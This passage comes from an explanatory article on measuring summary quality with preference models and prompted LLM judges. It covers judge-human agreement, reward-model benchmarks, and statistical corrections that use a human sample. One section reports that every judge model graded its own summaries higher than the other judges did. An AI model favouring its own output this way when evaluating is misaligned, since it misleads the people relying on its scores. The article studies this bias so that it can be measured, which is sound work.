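| Conciseness | 72.2% | 77.6% |

The judges' scores agreed with people's most on informativeness, one of the two qualities on which the raters found machine summaries weakest. This agreement makes a prompted judge a useful complement to a preference model, which can score fluent text too highly. All five judges also graded the human summaries higher than the machine ones on informativeness and faithfulness.

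These percentages may overstate agreement on pairs of machine summaries. A third of the pairs included the human summary, which raters usually preferred, so those pairs were probably easier to judge. But the study also reports Kendall correlations of 0.61 to 0.78, which would mean agreement on 80% to 89% of pairs if there were no ties. Perhaps the study counted ties as disagreements in the percentages but not in the correlations.

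The study also shows why a model should not judge its own summaries. Liu and colleagues normally left out each judge's grades for its own work, then repeated the analysis with those grades included. This changed the human lead over GPT-5.4 in coherence from +0.02 to −0.13 points on the five-point scale. Because GPT-5.4 was one of five judges, a shift of 0.15 means it graded its own coherence about 0.75 points higher than the other four did on average. For faithfulness, the same calculation gives 0.3 points for Kimi and 1.15 for Claude. Every judge favoured itself on all four qualities, which general leniency can't explain, because the judges can't all be more lenient than one another.

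Leaving out a judge's grades for its own summaries does not remove biases all the judges share. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on similar data may reward the same style.

Smaller models did much worse in the December 2025 study by Sadeghi and colleagues, who compared GPT models' grades with the expert grades in SummEval. GPT-4o-mini's grades had a correlation with the experts' of 0.41 for relevance and 0.21 for coherence. For GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, the correlations were 0.20 for relevance and 0.35 for coherence. A developer who picked a cheap judge because it graded one quality well could easily find that it graded another poorly.

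The researchers also looked for measurable features that went with high grades. For both people and GPT models, the strongest link was with how predictable the summary was to a small language model given the article. Telling the judges which features mattered to people, such as word count and the number of difficult words, raised the correlations by at most 0.06. Even that gain is ambiguous, since a judge that gives more weight to word count may agree with people more often because it has adopted their preference for length.

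A prompted judge may not be the best choice for checking accuracy alone, because the 2025 judges that Gehrmann tested matched human verdicts less closely than a metric trained for the task.

### What preference-model benchmarks measure

A developer who wants a ready-made preference model will probably look at a public benchmark first, but summaries have nearly disappeared from the main ones. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) included 9,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, but grouped them with three other older datasets and gave that group half the weight of each of the four other groups. Summaries therefore determined only 1/36 of the final score. Guessing on every summary instead of getting 75% right would lower a model's score by less than one point. The eighth-best open model in the original results got 48.4% on the group of older datasets, slightly worse than guessing,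 and still scored 77.4 overall.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has no category for summaries. It tests factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of the 1,865 cases, the model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested prompted judges on five of its six categories.

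The benchmark compares preference models and prompted judges directly. In the original results, the best preference model, with only eight billion parameters, scored 84.1% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, scored 79.5%. The preference model was nine points ahead on factual accuracy, and Gemini was twelve ahead on mathematics. However, the researchers used two language models to label which answers in the accuracy category were factually correct, and only spot-checked the labels. An answer containing an error that both models missed could therefore be counted as correct.

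Preference models that score higher on this benchmark also tend to do better at best-of-n selection, at least on the tasks that Malik and colleagues tried. They had 113 models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas, but did not test summarising. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

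The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Among the 17 preference models used for training, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some with high scores produced much worse chatbots, mostly because the preference model and the chatbot came from different families of language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training.

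Other benchmarks have similar gaps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes several, including one built from 16,000 human choices on Chatbot Arena. Another, RM-Bench, tests whether a model detects small errors and avoids favouring answers for their style in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. *R3* (2025) therefore tests summarisation separately, using news summaries that people had graded for faithfulness, coherence and relevance. Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks are much use for preference models, since each organisation wants its model to reward different things. The most informative test for summaries usually uses some human choices between summaries of the developer's own documents.

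### Correcting the average with a human sample

Human choices on a small random sample can show how far the preference model's average is off. The developer measures the gap between the people's average and the model's average on the sample, then adds it to the model's average on the full set. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as a sum of two averages:

estimate = average of f over all N pairs + average of (Y − f) over the n sampled pairs

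Here f is 1 if the model prefers summariser A and 0 if it prefers B, and Y records a human rater's preference in the same way. If the people in the sample are typical, the estimate is right on average even when the model is badly biased.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied a version of this idea to news summaries in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), before preference models were common. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the approach to many other statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and proved that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model.

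Suppose a preference model compares summarisers A and B on 10,000 documents and prefers A's summary on 68% of them. The developer picks 200 of these pairs at random and asks one person to judge each:

| | People prefer A | People prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers A | 91 | 41 |
| Model prefers B | 19 | 49 |

On this sample, the model prefers A on 132 pairs, or 66%, and people prefer A on 110, or 55%. The human rate is 11 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 68 − 11 = 57%.

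The correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the human choices alone, which have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or 3.5 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends mainly on how much Y − f varies. Y − f is 1 on 19 pairs, −1 on 41 and 0 on the other 140, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.11² = 0.288. This gives a standard error of √(0.288/200), or 3.8 points, and the uncertainty in the 68% adds almost nothing. The developer would have done better to ignore the model and report 55%.

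### Giving the model less weight

The solution is to use only part of the model's information. Rearranged, with a weight w, the formula becomes:

estimate = people's average on the sample + w × (model's average on all pairs − model's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the same correction as before, and a weight of 0 gives the human result alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight from the data. The best weight is approximately the covariance of the two judges' choices divided by the variance of the model's choices. In the example, both prefer A on 45.5% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.455 − 0.55 × 0.66 = 0.092. The variance of the model's choices is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so the weight is about 0.41.

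| | Estimate for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 pairs | 68.0% | 0.5 |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 55.0% | 3.5 |
| Correction with full weight | 57.0% | 3.8 |
| Correction with a weight of 0.41 | 55.8% | 3.2 |

The first row is the most misleading, because its standard error does not include the model's bias. Its 95% interval is about 67% to 69%, while the weighted estimate's is about 49% to 62%. The model's scores alone make A look clearly better, but once the developer includes the human choices, A is only probably better, and the two could still be equal.

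The same thing happens with real judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to estimate win rates whose true values were between 45% and 52%. When the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. Intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should.

A correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In simulations by Arawjo, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was greatest when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has very little random error, even a small bias looks statistically significant.

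### Why the saving is small

In the example, the weighted correction reduces the variance by about 15%, so the developer could get the precision of 200 human ratings from about 170. The gain is modest even though the model agrees with people 70% of the time, which would be a respectable result on Reddit summaries.

With a very large number of scored pairs, the share of ratings saved equals the squared correlation between the model's choices and the raters'. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. If A and B each win about half the time, a judge reaches 0.4 by agreeing with raters on about 82% of comparisons, and 0.2 by agreeing on about 72%. OpenAI's larger preference model agreed with a rater on 70.8% of comparisons, which would put it below 0.2.

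The upper threshold may be impossible to reach on such material. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect judge would agree with a single rater on 69% to 80% of Reddit comparisons, because the rater makes mistakes. At 80% agreement, the squared correlation is 0.36.

Chaganty and colleagues separate these two causes in a formula. If ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average human grade, and γ is the variance between raters of the same summary divided by the variance between summaries, then:

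share of ratings saved = ρ²/(1 + γ)

For overall grades of news summaries, γ was about 1, so even a perfect automatic score could save only half of the ratings. With the measures available in 2018, including ROUGE, the saving on summaries and answers to questions was 7% to 13%. The researchers proved that no other unbiased method using the same information can guarantee a lower variance, so a larger saving requires a better automatic score or less noisy ratings.

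The researchers reduced the noise by asking people to correct each summary instead of grading it, then measuring how much had changed. This lowered γ to 0.36. But each corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a grade, and the number of corrections measures something slightly different from overall quality. The study also covered only how well the summaries were written, not whether they contained the right information.

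Asking several people about each pair would also reduce the noise, but as with training comparisons, the money is usually better spent on new pairs.

### Choosing the human sample

The correction works only if the sample resembles the full set. A developer who asks people about only the pairs with close scores will measure the model's errors on hard cases and apply them to easy ones. The raters should also not know which summariser wrote each summary, since knowing can change their choice.

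A developer should not reuse a correction for a new summariser either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this is risky because a judge may make different errors on each model. If a preference model overrates long summaries, a correction based on short summaries will be too small for a summariser that writes long ones. The paper also finds that corrected estimates can become unstable when the human sample is small. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human ratings to calculate a correction, but this is a bare minimum, since 200 left so much uncertainty in the example.

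Another method allows for some differences between the sample and the full set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's accuracy on pairs where A is really better and its accuracy on pairs where B is. In the example, the model chose A on 91 of the 110 pairs where people chose A (83%) and on 41 of the 90 where people chose B (46%). If A is really better on a share p of all pairs, the model should choose A on 0.83p + 0.46(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to 0.68, the share on which the model did choose A, gives a p of about 60%.

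This estimate stays valid even if A wins more often in the full set than in the sample, as long as the two rates stay the same. But its standard error in the example is about eight points, because the rates (83% and 46%) are so close that a small error in either changes the result a lot. With a judge this weak, it is better to use a random sample and the weighted correction.

### What to report with the scores

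A reader cannot interpret a preference model's average score without knowing which comparisons the model learned from. The developer should state what kinds of documents those comparisons covered, who chose between the summaries and which summarisers wrote them. A model trained on Reddit posts may still be useful for legal summaries, but readers should know that its scores there are uncertain until people have checked them.

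The report should also give the average length of each summariser's output and, if the lengths differ, an estimate of the result at equal length. Agreement with people should be measured on a fresh sample of the summaries being compared, since agreement on the model's own held-back comparisons can be much higher. It is better to publish all four counts, as in the table of 200 pairs, than the agreement rate alone. Readers cannot tell from the 70% agreement rate in the example that the model favoured A far more often than people did, and they need the counts to calculate the correction themselves.

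Finally, the developer should state whether they ever used the score as a target for optimisation or selection. They should report the KL divergence for reinforcement learning and the number of candidates for best-of-n selection. They should also disclose less obvious uses, such as filtering the training data or choosing which of ten versions of a summariser to release. In each case, the summaries that people judge have to be sampled after the score was used.
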